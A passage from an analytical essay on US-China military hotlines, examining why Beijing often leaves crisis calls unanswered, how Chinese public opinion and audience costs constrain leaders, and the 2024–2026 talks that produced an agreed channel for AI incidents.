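China's list of cancellations did not include the presidential line or the Defense Telephone Link, so both emergency lines formally remained in place. But it did include the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, where officials were supposed to review every proposed call once a year under the 2015 annex and discuss what had happened. China thus removed the main occasion for discussing why calls failed, six months before the next failed call.

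Restoring military talks took most of a year. In May 2024 Austin met the new defence minister, Dong Jun, for over an hour in Singapore. Teng and Abbugao (2024) describe this as the first substantive face-to-face meeting between the two countries' defence chiefs in 18 months. Austin said telephone calls between commanders would resume in the coming months, and Admiral Samuel Paparo of Indo-Pacific Command spoke to the head of the PLA's Southern Theatre Command that September. Two months later Dong declined to meet Austin. Robertson (2024) describes this as the first breakdown in military talks in a year.

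Lower-level talks continued into Donald Trump's second term, including an MMCA meeting in Shanghai in April 2025. The Watch, an American military magazine, quotes Politico's judgement that the talks of this period had produced no reliable way for either top leaders or forces at sea and in the air to communicate in a crisis.

Relations then warmed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dong in Malaysia on 31 October 2025 and afterwards announced that the two countries would set up direct military channels (San Mateo Daily Journal, *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels*). American officials again asked for a wider range of military contacts at talks that December, according to the *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025) from the U.S. Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. In July 2026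 Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, said communication between the militaries was "stronger than it has been in years". He may well be right, but he was speaking at a celebration of the PLA's anniversary at the Chinese embassy (Robson 2026).

On his visit to Washington that September, Xi called for regular military dialogue to prevent crises, according to Geo News' *Xi calls for regular military dialogue with US to prevent crisis* (2026). The two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) says the militaries would conclude a memorandum on this "as soon as possible". At the summit, the two governments also agreed to create a separate channel for AI incidents.

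The Crisis Communications Working Group met in Washington on 2–3 November 2026. A Pentagon director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia led the American delegation, and her counterpart was a senior colonel and deputy bureau head in the PLA's foreign relations office. They discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The American account describes the meetings as annual, but the Chinese defence ministry called this the group's fourth, which would mean four meetings in six years if the count starts in 2020.

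A reporter asked China's defence ministry about rumours that Hegseth and the US Pacific commander would soon visit China. The spokesman neither confirmed nor denied them, and said only that the two defence establishments were coordinating on dialogue at various levels, according to Xinhua's *国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026). Neither government's account of the November meeting mentions a signed memorandum. Military contact in late 2026 was regular and fairly cordial, but a year after Hegseth announced new channels, officials were still discussing what those channels should be.

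### China's lines with other countries

China's other hotlines should work well if its reluctance were aimed only at the United States, and some do. China Brief describes at least six lines between Chinese and Indian units along their disputed border, where the two armies have clashed several times. Battalion and brigade commanders can use them to talk immediately, without an appointment. However, this assessment rests on Indian press reports of what the lines allow, and there is no published log of calls.

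In August 2023, during a quarrel over the South China Sea, Chinese officials did not answer Philippine calls on a line set up for maritime incidents. Vietnam also disputes parts of that sea with China, but their relations were friendlier, and in 2024 the two countries agreed to set up a hotline between the Vietnamese navy and the PLA's Southern Theatre Command. The agreement shows that they were willing to set up a line, but it is little evidence of whether anyone would answer it in a clash.

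Although Japan is an American ally and has its own territorial dispute with China, the Chinese and Japanese defence ministers opened a hotline with a call in May 2023, weeks before Beijing refused a direct military line with Washington. The opening call was ceremonial, so this too is evidence about China's willingness to set up hotlines, not its willingness to use them under pressure.

China's reluctance therefore extends beyond the United States, but it varies by country. The Philippine and Vietnamese cases suggest that the state of relations matters. The rank of the people a line connects probably matters too. The Indian lines connect officers who need to settle what a patrol is doing on a particular ridge, while most of the American lines connect senior people whose conversation would itself be a political event. Because the Indian and American lines differ in both country and rank, comparing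 them can't separate the two explanations.

In February 2011 the commander of the US Seventh Fleet said that Chinese warships ignored his ships' calls in Asian waters but made contact during anti-piracy patrols in the Gulf of Aden. The navies and the kind of call were the same in both places, but the setting differed. In the Gulf the ships were protecting merchant traffic from pirates, while near China they were often there because of each other.

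### The calls that nobody reports

The table of attempts cannot show how often China answers, because refused calls get reported and answered ones often don't. The Pentagon disclosed Wei's refusal within three days. Milley's calls to Li drew public attention only in September 2021, almost eleven months after the first, when a book by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported that Milley had promised to warn Li before any American attack. Those calls are the best-known success, and they might still be missing from the record without that controversy.

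The rules also discourage both governments from disclosing what was said on a call. Under the 2014 memorandum on notifications (U.S. Department of Defense, 2014), neither side should disclose the content of a notification to third parties without the other's written approval. The 2015 annex includes calls on the Defense Telephone Link among the notifications. A government may therefore need permission to describe a useful call, but it can freely complain that a call never took place.

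The annex asks officials to review all proposed calls every year, so the two governments may well have a complete count. The annex also allows, but does not require, a joint public statement on the results. Publishing a list of dates, ranks and response times would settle most of the uncertainty without revealing what anyone said.

A fuller record would probably show more answered calls, but many would be routine calls from calm periods, like those of 2013. They would raise the overall success rate, but we would learn little from them about crises. The bias is likely to be smaller for big public confrontations, because reporters ask at the time whether the two sides are talking. It could be large for minor incidents that officers settled by telephone before anyone else heard of them. An AI incident that both governments wanted to keep quiet would start in that second group, where the public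 evidence is thinnest.

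## Why Beijing leaves calls unanswered

Chinese staff usually answered the Defense Telephone Link, according to David Sedney, who negotiated it for the Pentagon. They took test calls and thanked Americans for holiday greetings. If the subject was sensitive, they promised to check and call back when their leaders were ready, but then nothing happened. *‘It just rang’* (2023), an Associated Press analysis in Macau Daily Times, includes his account. It also quotes Kristen Gunness, a Pentagon adviser during the March 2009 confrontation at sea, who recalls a call that nobody answered. Officials from the two sides spoke roughly 24 hours later.

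So the equipment mostly works, and the delay arises somewhere between the duty officer and the person who can approve a reply. Analysts have at least five explanations for the delay, which differ on whether a better line would help.

### Waiting for permission

The simplest explanation is that nobody may speak until the Party has decided what to say. Passey (2024), in *Why Military-To-Military Communication With China Won't Stop A War*, argues that no one will ever answer the phone without Party authorisation. Freeman and McFarland add that a junior official who dealt directly with a foreign government could be accused of being under foreign influence.

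Chinese experts have complained for years about how long Beijing takes to decide on a response. Johnston (2016), in *The Evolution of Interstate Security Crisis-Management Theory and Practice in China*, reports their view that, before Xi's reforms, departments sent problems up to the leaders without worked-out options. The leaders had to settle what was at stake and how far to trust the reports before they could choose a response. The Central Military Commission would not take direction from the civilian government, so soldiers and diplomats could hardly coordinate until the Politburo Standing Committee told them to. Xi's concentration of power has probably reduced the bargaining, but officials still need the leaders' permission to respond.

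American callers may also be calling the wrong ministry. According to Wu Xinbo, the Foreign Ministry handles contact with foreigners in a political-military crisis, and the PLA is not supposed to speak for the government. In 2008, as the two sides were agreeing on the Defense Telephone Link, he predicted that a military hotline would have limited use because officers would say little without approval or would not be allowed to talk at all.

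Beijing may also leave calls unanswered because its leaders have not heard the news. Victor Cha of CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that people in the Chinese system want above all to avoid blame, so nobody wants to take bad news to the top. The false report from Lingshui in 2001 and the diplomat's surprise in 2023 are both consistent with this.

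### What Chinese experts recommend

Chinese writing on crisis management favours talking. Chinese researchers borrowed heavily from American work on it, and by 2007 a Chinese foundation and the Carnegie Endowment had accepted a shared list of principles. These include communicating clearly and constantly, keeping goals limited, letting the adversary back down without losing face and not turning conflicts of interest into moral ones. Johnston also cites a study from the PLA's National Defense University, according to which direct contact between top leaders restrains escalation better than deterrence or sanctions alone.

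Older Chinese principles give a caller less hope of an answer. Johnston explains that in Mao's maxim, "just" means not attacking unprovoked but reserving the right to retaliate. "Advantageous" means preparing fully and avoiding losses from overambitious goals, and "restrained" means stopping short of total victory. The security analyst Zhang Tuosheng discusses the same maxim in a 2011 paper, available from CSIS as *Research on China's Behavior in International Military Security Crises*. He adds a newer rule, "fighting without breaking", which means competing hard while avoiding military conflict.

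An official who follows these ideas in order would first establish that China is in the right, then bargain, then stop in time. None of these steps requires a conversation in the first hour, and the first is a reason to avoid one, because talking before anyone has settled who is at fault can imply that both sides share the blame.

Wu Xinbo writes that in practice, China's first reaction to a crisis is to determine who is responsible rather than how to manage it. If the other side is at fault, China expects it to make amends first. Johnston sees the same preference and points out that it conflicts with the principle of not moralising.

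Some PLA writing goes further and treats escalation as a way to control a crisis. Under the doctrine of "war control", credible threats to escalate can limit how far a war spreads and how long it lasts. One edition of *Science of Strategy*, a National Defense University text, lists eight signals in rising order of severity, from public statements to limited attacks. Attacks on the adversary's information systems are sixth. Lyle Morris and Kyle Marcrum's *Another “hotline” with China isn't the answer*, published by Pacific Forum, quotes a translation of the 2020 edition that recommends "appropriate actual combat methods" if deterrence fails. If a general called to reassure the Americans partway through this escalation, the call would weaken the signal.

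It is hard to know how much weight leaders give any of this. In Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow's *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, Joel Wuthnow doubts that top officers share the outlook of civilian scholars like Zhang. The military texts are closer to what officers learn, but in the three crises China did not get near the top of the list. Johnston suggests that leaders may use Mao's maxim mainly at home, to justify a concession once they have made enough demands.

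### Silence as pressure

Beijing may also refuse calls because Washington wants them. Morris and Marcrum think hotlines help China's leaders show resolve, assign blame and stall until they have the most leverage. Ely Ratner, then a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate in 2023 that China opened and closed channels to show whether it was pleased with the United States.

Some Chinese sources support this explanation. Johnston reports that Wang Yong of the National Defense University thinks suspending diplomatic ties is sometimes useful in a crisis. Zhang describes a similar case from September 2010. After Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, China suspended all exchanges at vice-ministerial level and above but kept up what Zhang calls necessary diplomatic contacts. The crisis eased after Japan released the captain.

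The Defence Ministry describes its silences as punishment. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, its spokesman Wu Qian called China's countermeasures, including the cancellation of military talks, a "necessary warning" (Jiang Chenglong, 2022, *China's Defense Ministry defends cancellation of military talks*). According to China Daily, Tan Kefei later said that the United States had deliberately created a major crisis and that working-level contact had never stopped. Tan gave a similar reason for China's refusal of Austin's call in 2023.

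These statements are the most direct evidence Beijing has published of its motives. But the ministry would probably have said much the same if the real reason were that the minister had no permission to talk, because a spokesman is unlikely to announce that.

Beijing may also leave calls unanswered because uncertainty keeps American forces cautious. Michael Green, who worked on Asia in George W. Bush's White House, told The Christian Science Monitor that the Chinese "want us to be anxious and nervous". A pilot who cannot predict China's reaction may keep further away. Johnston finds similar reasoning in PLA texts, which also suggest that a weaker country should reveal less so that a stronger one overestimates its strength. Freeman and McFarland cite two Chinese scholars who also connect secrecy with military weakness. Hu Bo argues that China is too weak militarily to be as open as the United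 States, and Wu Riqiang argues that Beijing puts building its retaliatory forces ahead of reassurance.

Cha, unlike Green, doubts that China is being unpredictable on purpose. A study from China's National Defense University advises leaders generally to hide their intentions, but to correct an adversary's misperception if it puts China at a disadvantage. A leader who followed this advice would take a call if American confusion might lead to an attack on China.

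### The seat belt and the speeding driver

Chinese leaders believe that hotlines and rules for encounters encourage the United States to take risks near China. Freeman and McFarland compare these measures to "seatbelts for speeders", because a driver who feels protected may drive faster. Green gives the same explanation, saying that the Chinese do not want to make existing American patrols any easier.

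Beijing's complaint is serious, because in each case Washington had already done what China objected to, so the call could only be about how China should react. Washington refused to change its reconnaissance flights, an ocean away from the United States, before the collision that killed a Chinese pilot, and it resumed them five weeks later. Clinton tried to reach Jiang in 1999 while NATO was still bombing Yugoslavia. Austin called Wei after the United States had shot down the balloon. In 2022 Wang Yi accused the Americans of "creating a problem first, then using it" for their own strategic ends, Ng reported in the South China Morning Post.

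From this point of view, China gains little from a call and gives something up, because a general who discusses how to make an American patrol safer has partly accepted that the patrol will continue. Defence Minister Li Shangfu told a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that the best way to prevent incidents was for foreign military ships and aircraft to "not come close to our waters and airspace", according to Michigan Public (2023). He was defending a Chinese warship that had just cut across the path of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait. PBS's *China defends its actions in warship incident involving U.S., Canada* (2023) reports that he said China did not object to innocent passage but regarded freedom of navigation patrols as a provocation. A few months earlier, Tan had told Washington more generally to match its words with deeds if it wanted better military communication, according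 to the South China Morning Post.

The United States answers that its patrols are lawful, that stopping them would concede the dispute, and that a call could protect Chinese crews as well as American ones. The complaint also fits the balloon crisis poorly, because China's own aircraft started it and American diplomats had protested three days before the shootdown. Ignoring calls probably doesn't reduce the patrols either, since the United States has continued them through periods when China answered nothing. But Li's speech suggests that China's leaders believe hotlines encourage patrols, and that belief would explain the unanswered calls even if they are wrong.

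### What each explanation predicts

These explanations can all be partly true, but they imply different things about who will answer and when.

| Explanation | Who answers | When | Would a better line help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials lack permission | Diplomats with an agreed script, and officers later if at all | Once the leaders have a position | Yes, if staff can accept a message without replying to it |
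| Nobody reports bad news | Someone who does not know the facts | Once the leaders hear from another source | Yes, if it reaches the leaders' own staff |
| Silence is pressure | Junior officials, while senior ones refuse | After an American concession, or once Beijing wants something | Not much |
| Uncertainty deters | Nobody who could explain China's intentions | When American confusion endangers China | Only close to war |
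| Hotlines encourage patrols | Officers far from China sooner than those near it | When the subject is not American operations near China | Perhaps, for other subjects |

The need for permission does not fully explain China's silence in 1999. The leaders had their demands ready by 10 May at the latest, but Jiang did not speak to Clinton until 14 May, even though he was the top leader and his colleagues had agreed on a position. American behaviour changed in between, as Clinton apologised in public and signed the book of condolence. Wu Xinbo writes that such steps created the atmosphere for the call. Lack of a position may explain the first two days of silence, but pressure, or the fear of a bad conversation that Wu Baiyi describes, explains the rest better.

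In the first twelve hours of the EP-3 crisis, however, Beijing had not yet made any demands that silence could support. Wu Xinbo, citing a senior Chinese diplomat, says the leaders concluded from the initial reports that the collision was an accident and that they should resolve the matter soon. Even so, they did not agree on how until the third day. Wu concedes that the Foreign Ministry could have returned the embassy's calls earlier, if only to say how the crew was. Once its diplomats had instructions, they met Prueher repeatedly.

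Green also recalls that Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang during that crisis and failed each time. Green was on the White House staff then, so the figure is less likely to be a garbled version of the 12-hour wait. But Wu criticises Bush for speaking in public when he could have contacted Jiang privately, which is hard to reconcile with Green's account. If Green is right, Bush could not get through while his ambassador was meeting Chinese officials daily, which fits the pressure explanation better.

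Pressure is also the best explanation for Beijing's behaviour in 2022. Pelosi's visit was expected, and American officials told Freeman and McFarland that it was like "watching two trains on a collision path". Beijing then withheld senior contact but kept some lower-level contact going. In August 2023, with high-level talks still frozen, Wu Qian insisted that military communication "has not stopped", and China had just attended a meeting of defence chiefs hosted by the US, according to the South China Morning Post's *China spells out ‘obstacles’ to resuming high-level military talks with the US*. The cancelled talks resumed only after Biden and Xi met that November, as Perry World House's *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* notes.

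Beijing seems to have been confused in the first 38 hours of the balloon crisis, then to have refused calls after the shootdown. Wei's refusal looks more like a decision than a delay, though it could also have reflected the division of labour Wu Xinbo describes, which leaves talking to diplomats rather than officers.

The successful calls had little to do with blame. Chen (2023), in *A Crisis in Communication*, recalls that Clinton used the presidential line in 1998 to ask Jiang to help talk Pakistan out of testing nuclear weapons. Chen thinks General Li took Milley's call in January 2021 largely because Beijing was unsure where American politics was heading. China was the nervous side that time and wanted information.

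The best evidence for the seat-belt explanation is that Chinese warships ignored American calls near China but made contact in the Gulf of Aden, where the Americans were not patrolling against them. Lack of permission could explain this difference only if Beijing had given its captains more freedom to talk in the Gulf, and it may well have done so. The direct lines between Chinese and Indian battalion commanders also suggest that leaders can give permission in advance when they want to, so Passey is too pessimistic in treating Party control as an absolute barrier.

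I give most weight to two explanations, that officials need permission to answer and that leaders use silence to apply pressure. In the first hours, and sometimes for two or three days, officials are silent because they have no instructions and the leaders are still deciding who is to blame. After that, silence is usually deliberate and tends to last until Washington makes a gesture or Beijing wants something. The seat-belt belief probably affects how much the leaders will authorise in advance. Fear of reporting bad news may lengthen the first stage, but it cannot explain refusals by leaders who already know what happened.

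The least useful explanation is that Beijing ignores calls to keep Washington uncertain. In 1999 and 2001 Beijing told Washington fairly quickly what it wanted, which fits poorly with that aim. A preference for uncertainty may help explain why the PLA dislikes detailed rules for encounters, but it doesn't explain much about why particular calls went unanswered.

This ranking is tentative because Washington can't tell whether a minister who doesn't answer has orders not to talk or has no orders at all. The 1999 and 2001 cases are easier to interpret because Chinese scholars later described when the leaders made their decisions. Nobody has published an equivalent account for 2022 or 2023.

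### Would another hotline help?

Morris and Marcrum think another hotline would give Americans false hope. They would rather Washington decide who speaks for it in a crisis, rehearse this across its agencies, and discuss with Beijing what each side means by "crisis management". Passey calls the effort to improve communication political theatre. Wuthnow expects practical proposals such as hotlines to have little effect inside the Chinese bureaucracy unless the two leaders first reach a political understanding.

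A hotline could still help, because a message can be useful before anyone answers it, as on the old link between Washington and Moscow. Freeman and McFarland, who are sceptical of hotlines, support a proposal by the risk expert Christian Ruhl for a text line that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. A junior official could confirm receipt without needing approval, and the leaders could read the message while they were still deciding. This would address the permission problem. It might also help a little when silence is pressure, since a leader who refuses to talk may still want to know what the other side says. But Sedney's story is a warning, because Chinese staff received those messages too and nothing followed.

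A hotline can also become useful once Beijing has decided to talk, as it did when Jiang finally spoke to Clinton. An analysis from ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore, partly credits the existing arrangements with pulling the two countries back from escalation, but calls their overall record patchy.

There is less agreement on how often to use the lines. Chen would reserve them for real emergencies, so that Chinese officials stop seeing them as a way for Washington to escape the consequences of its actions. But staff who handle only emergencies get little practice, and officials may disagree about what counts as an emergency.

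Prominence may be a disadvantage too, because cancelling a well-known channel is a more visible protest. Freeman and McFarland prefer quieter contacts and point to the talks that American and Chinese officials held from the 1950s until Henry Kissinger's visit in 1971. The meetings may have been little more than structured shouting matches, but they continued despite American nuclear threats, and some observers credit them with reducing the risk of war at several points.

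The seat-belt objection should be weaker for AI incidents, since a warning about runaway software does not make a reconnaissance flight any safer. It could return if Beijing thought Washington was tolerating reckless AI development and using the line to excuse the results. The habit of settling blame first may be a bigger obstacle. Johnston found that PLA specialists tended to think that identifying who was behind a cyber attack was very difficult, while many American experts were more confident. If that is still true, Chinese leaders could take longer to respond to an AI incident than they did to a collision between two planes. A text line would have an advantage here, because the Americans could send technical evidence for Chinese engineers to examine before either leader had to speak.

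## Protest and public opinion as limits on Chinese leaders

Chinese diplomats often tell foreigners that public anger leaves them little room to compromise. The Asan Forum's *Domestic Factors in China's International Relations Discourse* describes two views of this claim. In the first, popular nationalism drives policy because leaders want their decisions to be popular and commercial media appeal to nationalist readers. In the second, the Party's propaganda department and other agencies shape opinion to suit policies leaders have already chosen. If the first view is right, an angry public could push Beijing into a confrontation it doesn't want during a crisis. If the second is right, the anger is mostly a bargaining tactic.

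### Crowds in 1999, empty streets in 2001

After the embassy bombing, Chinese authorities bused students to the American embassy. After the EP-3 collision two years later, they prevented anti-American demonstrations. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that both decisions were signals to Washington.

She argues that a leader takes a real risk by allowing protests against foreigners, because the protesters may turn on the Party and are harder to disperse as their numbers grow. Allowing protests also makes it riskier for him to back down, because the crowd may see a concession as a betrayal. A foreign government that understands this has a reason to offer better terms. Stopping the protests is risky too, since it means suppressing patriots, so it is a believable sign that the leader wants room to settle.

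In a case study of the two crises, Weiss finds that China's handling of the protests affected how resolved American officials thought Beijing was. Her book *Powerful Patriots* extends the comparison to Japan. According to a summary by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR 2014), Beijing tolerated anti-Japanese protests in 1985, 2005 and 2012 but banned them in 1990 and 1996. This variation is hard to explain if nationalism leaves the government no choice.

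However, the 1999 and 2001 crises differed in much more than the policing of protests. Beijing had little to bargain with after the bombing. In 2001 it held the American crew, which gave it leverage without protests, and riots could have hurt its Olympic bid. Any of these differences could explain why the authorities kept the streets quiet in 2001, whether or not they meant to reassure Washington.

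The 1999 crowds also grew beyond what the authorities had planned, so American officials were partly seeing a policing failure. This is consistent with Weiss's argument, because protests are a believable signal only if the government might lose control of them. The argument is harder to reconcile with how easily the protests ended once the police required permits. Stopping them may have been less risky for the government than Weiss assumes.

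Taiwan is also hard to explain if Chinese leaders use protests mainly to gain leverage abroad. It matters more to Chinese nationalists than any other issue, and leverage would be most valuable there, yet Beijing has never allowed protests over it. Leaders probably think such protests would be too dangerous. This supports Weiss's point about risk but suggests that they use the tactic only when they expect to stay in control.

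In 2001 Beijing prevented protests but still rejected four American drafts before accepting "very sorry". Preventing protests probably helped at the end, because no crowd stood outside the Foreign Ministry to dispute the translation.

### How foreigners interpret the anger

Protests can help Beijing only if foreigners draw the conclusion it wants. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* reports a 2022 experiment on this in 11 countries, from India to New Zealand. Respondents read about an accidental collision at sea or a clash between border patrols. Both governments were handling the crisis in secret, while China made private threats. Respondents then learned that Beijing had made the crisis public through a threatening official statement, a wave of online warmongering or street protests in China.

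More than a third of respondents changed their minds about what their own government should do, and more of them moved towards confrontation than towards avoiding conflict. In some places, reactions depended on how the anger was expressed. Vietnamese respondents, for example, tended to see online nationalism as a bluff but took street protests more seriously.

The United States was not one of the 11 countries, but *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* (Chubb 2024) put similar questions to 799 international affairs experts, including Americans. After Beijing went public, American, British and Australian experts were more likely than those in six Asian countries to raise their estimates of China's resolve. But publicity did more to make experts favour a military response than to make them cautious. Weiss may therefore be right that foreigners believe the signal, but sending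 it may still leave Beijing worse off.

### What the People's Daily told its readers

Chinese readers had been following NATO's war for six weeks before the embassy was bombed. Zhou's *Shared Victimhood* examines how the People's Daily, the Party's official newspaper, covered Kosovo from January to June 1999. The newspaper presented Yugoslavia as a brave victim and NATO as a bully that used human rights as an excuse. It put phrases such as "stopping a humanitarian catastrophe" in quotation marks. One report blamed NATO's bombs for the flight of 36,000 civilians from Kosovo in a single day, although its United Nations source suggested that Serbian forces were deliberately driving Albanians out.

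After six weeks of this, an accident would have been hard to believe even if Washington had explained it perfectly. The coverage after the bombing then changed almost daily:

- **9 May:** The front page carried the deaths and the government's condemnation. A report on the student marches noted that the police had given permission and did not mention any violence.
- **10 May:** The paper reported Hu Jintao's speech, began to count discussions and interviews as forms of protest, and quoted students who wanted to study hard for their country.
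- **11 May:** The American and NATO apologies appeared on page 6, among reports of foreign condemnation. Commentaries called the strike premeditated.
- **From 13 May:** The main themes were mourning and patriotism. The paper honoured the dead journalists as martyrs, and many articles drew the lesson that China had to become stronger.

The first stories encouraged anger, and the later ones offered nonviolent ways to act on it. Zhou's study shows what the Party wanted people to read, not what they believed. The newspaper Zhou studied is a reasonable guide to the rest of the press, though, because provincial and city newspapers often reprinted its articles.

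In 2023 Beijing had no time to prepare its public, because the Pentagon broke the news of the balloon. It could still withhold details, such as who owned the airship, and it soon shifted attention from its own mistake to American overreaction. No one had died, and there were no protests to manage. The ministry's statements show only part of how Beijing controlled the news, because they don't reveal what censors deleted or what instructions editors received.

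### What backing down costs

An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down after taking a public stand. Chinese leaders don't face elections, but they may still fear public contempt. In *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime*, Li and Chen (2021) tested whether the Chinese public disapproves of empty threats, partly by repeating an American experiment by the political scientist Michael Tomz.

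In a 2014 survey, 3,261 Chinese adults were asked to imagine that one country had invaded another. Some read that China stayed out. Others read that China threatened to intervene, or sent forces, and then backed down. The table shows how many percentage points higher disapproval was in these cases than when China stayed out.

| What the government did before backing down | China | United States |
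|---|---|---|
| Threatened force | 12 | 16 |
| Displayed force | 7.5 | 16 |
| Used force, without casualties | 6.8 | 23 |
| Used force, with casualties | 13 | 32 |

In the American study, disapproval was much higher when the government had used force before backing down. In the Chinese study, disapproval did not rise steadily in this way, and Li and Chen suggest that people may give the government some credit for showing its strength. If so, Chinese leaders have more room than American ones to escalate and then back down. But the estimates are not very stable. The verbal threat raised disapproval by 5.6 points in the first round of the survey, which was not statistically significant, and by 14 points in the second.

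In 2015 the two researchers gave another 2,114 people a more realistic story, about a UN peacekeeping mission. Disapproval was 7.3 points higher when China promised troops but never sent them, and 10 points higher when it sent them but withdrew them halfway through, than when it promised none. About six in ten of those who disapproved of the broken promises said they were worried about China's reputation. This suggests the public dislikes inconsistency even when no Chinese territory is involved.

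In the invasion experiment, backing down raised disapproval by 14 points among people aged 30 and over, but by only 4.9 points among younger people. Weiss's analysis of five surveys finds that the public is more hawkish than dovish and that younger people may be the most hawkish. These findings can both be true, because someone can want a tough policy without minding much when the government bluffs.

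### Which words raise the cost and which lower it

Leaders can partly control public disapproval of inaction through what they say. In two experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes, Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, found that people disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force. Vague threats raised approval even when the government then did nothing. This may help explain why Beijing's language is often much harsher than its behaviour. They also found that approval rose when the government justified restraint by pointing to future success. The People's Daily had used much the same message in May 1999, when it told angry readers that China needed to grow stronger.

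Quarrels over blame are riskier. In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (2022), Dafoe, Liu and colleagues combined two survey experiments with evidence from a real event and found that leaders who denounce a foreign provocation face more disapproval if they then don't act tough, even if they exaggerated the provocation or were recalling an old one. By this logic, each article that called the embassy bombing premeditated increased the disapproval Jiang would face if he settled.

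Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, asked how leaders might get out of a crisis once the public is already angry. Their 2015 experiment described a conflict with Japan and gave respondents one of five accounts of why the government backed down:

- it would use economic sanctions instead of force
- China is a peaceful nation
- a conflict would damage China's development
- the United Nations would mediate
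- the United States had made military threats.

The first four could soften public opposition. According to Quek and Johnston, only the last pushed the leaders' approval below the baseline. This is another reason to think Prueher was right to decline an aircraft carrier in 2001.

More recent work suggests that foreign military action does not always harden Chinese opinion. *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* reports that Western military action in response to the invasion reduced Chinese support for an outright invasion of Taiwan, though it barely affected support for milder coercion. This finding and the earlier one can both be right, because Western help for Ukraine shows Chinese citizens how damaging a war could be, whereas a threat aimed at China during a dispute makes compromise humiliating.

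American officials may not help their case by asking the Chinese public to see a dispute from the American side. Parallel experiments in China and the United States, listed on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, found that taking the other side's perspective can backfire when people feel that their identity or goals are under threat.

### What the experiments cannot show

Respondents in these studies mostly judged hypothetical disputes, many of them over territory, which Chinese schools and media treat as sacred. A software accident might not arouse the same feelings. The closest evidence comes from *Harnessing the Masses*, a doctoral dissertation that uses survey experiments to study the US-China trade war. It finds that people weigh the economic consequences, and that support for hawkish policies can fall far enough to give leaders a reason to back down.

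The samples are another problem. Li and Chen drew theirs from an online panel whose members were younger, better educated and more urban than the country as a whole. Respondents seem to have been less afraid to answer honestly than one might expect, since 41 per cent of those in the invasion experiment disapproved of what the government did. But giving an opinion a minute after reading one paragraph is very different from giving one after reading the People's Daily for six weeks.

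Disapproval also has to reach the leaders to limit what they do. When Li and Chen asked critics in one round how they would express their disapproval, about half said they would forward posts online, just under a quarter said they would write their own, and just under a quarter said they would do nothing. The listed answers did not include protest. A 12-point rise in disapproval might therefore mean only more online criticism for censors to handle, or it might mean something much more serious, such as protest.

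The largest gap in the evidence concerns what leaders believe the public thinks, which no experiment has tested on the Politburo Standing Committee. Leaders who remember past unrest may fear a small protest far more than the surveys would justify, and that fear could make them either tougher towards Washington or quicker to end a dispute. The evidence does suggest that leaders have the most freedom before they say anything publicly. Beijing chooses whether to publicise an incident, whether to call it a provocation and whether to let people march, and each choice limits what it can do next.

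### An incident the public has not heard of

Beijing has handled serious crises quietly when it wanted to, even after deaths. Dozens of soldiers died in clashes on the Chinese-Indian border in 2020, but Asia Society notes that Beijing tried to minimise what its public knew. It had been more vocal in 2017, when Indian troops blocked a Chinese road-building project on land that China and Bhutan both claim. During that 72-day standoff, Beijing issued more than 20 official statements, and state media warned that the public was losing patience.

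An AI incident would often be easier to hide, because bystanders can't photograph a stolen model or a program loose in a network. If only the two governments knew about it, Beijing could shut down a system or admit a mistake without looking weak at home. The American experts in Chubb's survey seem to expect this. While the imaginary crisis was secret, they were more confident than experts from the other countries that China would back down.

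But secrecy also gives Beijing less reason to explain itself. In 2023 it explained the balloon only after the Pentagon went public. The Foreign Ministry may have needed time to check the facts, but without publicity it could have taken longer or said nothing. Private assurances are less convincing too, because the Chinese public cannot punish its leaders for breaking a promise it never heard about. If Beijing said privately that it had stopped a runaway AI program, Washington would want technical proof.

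A security company or a journalist could reveal the secret incident at any time. The period of secrecy is therefore most useful for working out the cause before either government tells its public who is to blame. In 1999 and 2001, Beijing publicly blamed the United States within a day, and it has never withdrawn either accusation.

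## What the two governments have agreed about AI incidents

In September 2026 Beijing and Washington agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither government seems to have announced that the channel works or said who would read the messages. The agreement came out of talks that began under Biden, lapsed after he left office and resumed under Trump in 2026.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

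At their November 2023 summit near San Francisco, Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), the White House said the leaders had affirmed the need to improve AI safety through government talks, while the Chinese statement only listed AI alongside subjects such as counter-narcotics.

Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese one. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that China treated the talks partly as a way to steady the relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised discussion of risk. China's choice of officials supports this argument. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Foreign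 Ministry sent its department for North America and Oceania, not its arms control department.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to an Asia Society analysis from the summer of 2026, this was the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached by then. The understanding didn't require either side to report anything to the other.

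The Geneva talks ended with the change of president in 2025. Asia Society attributes this to staffing, saying the participants were generalist diplomats and White House officials who had neither technical knowledge of the most advanced models nor authority over them. That may be part of the reason, but the State Department post that had helped lead the talks disappeared in the same transition, and talks staffed by engineers might have lost their political sponsors just as easily.

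### Trade negotiators take over

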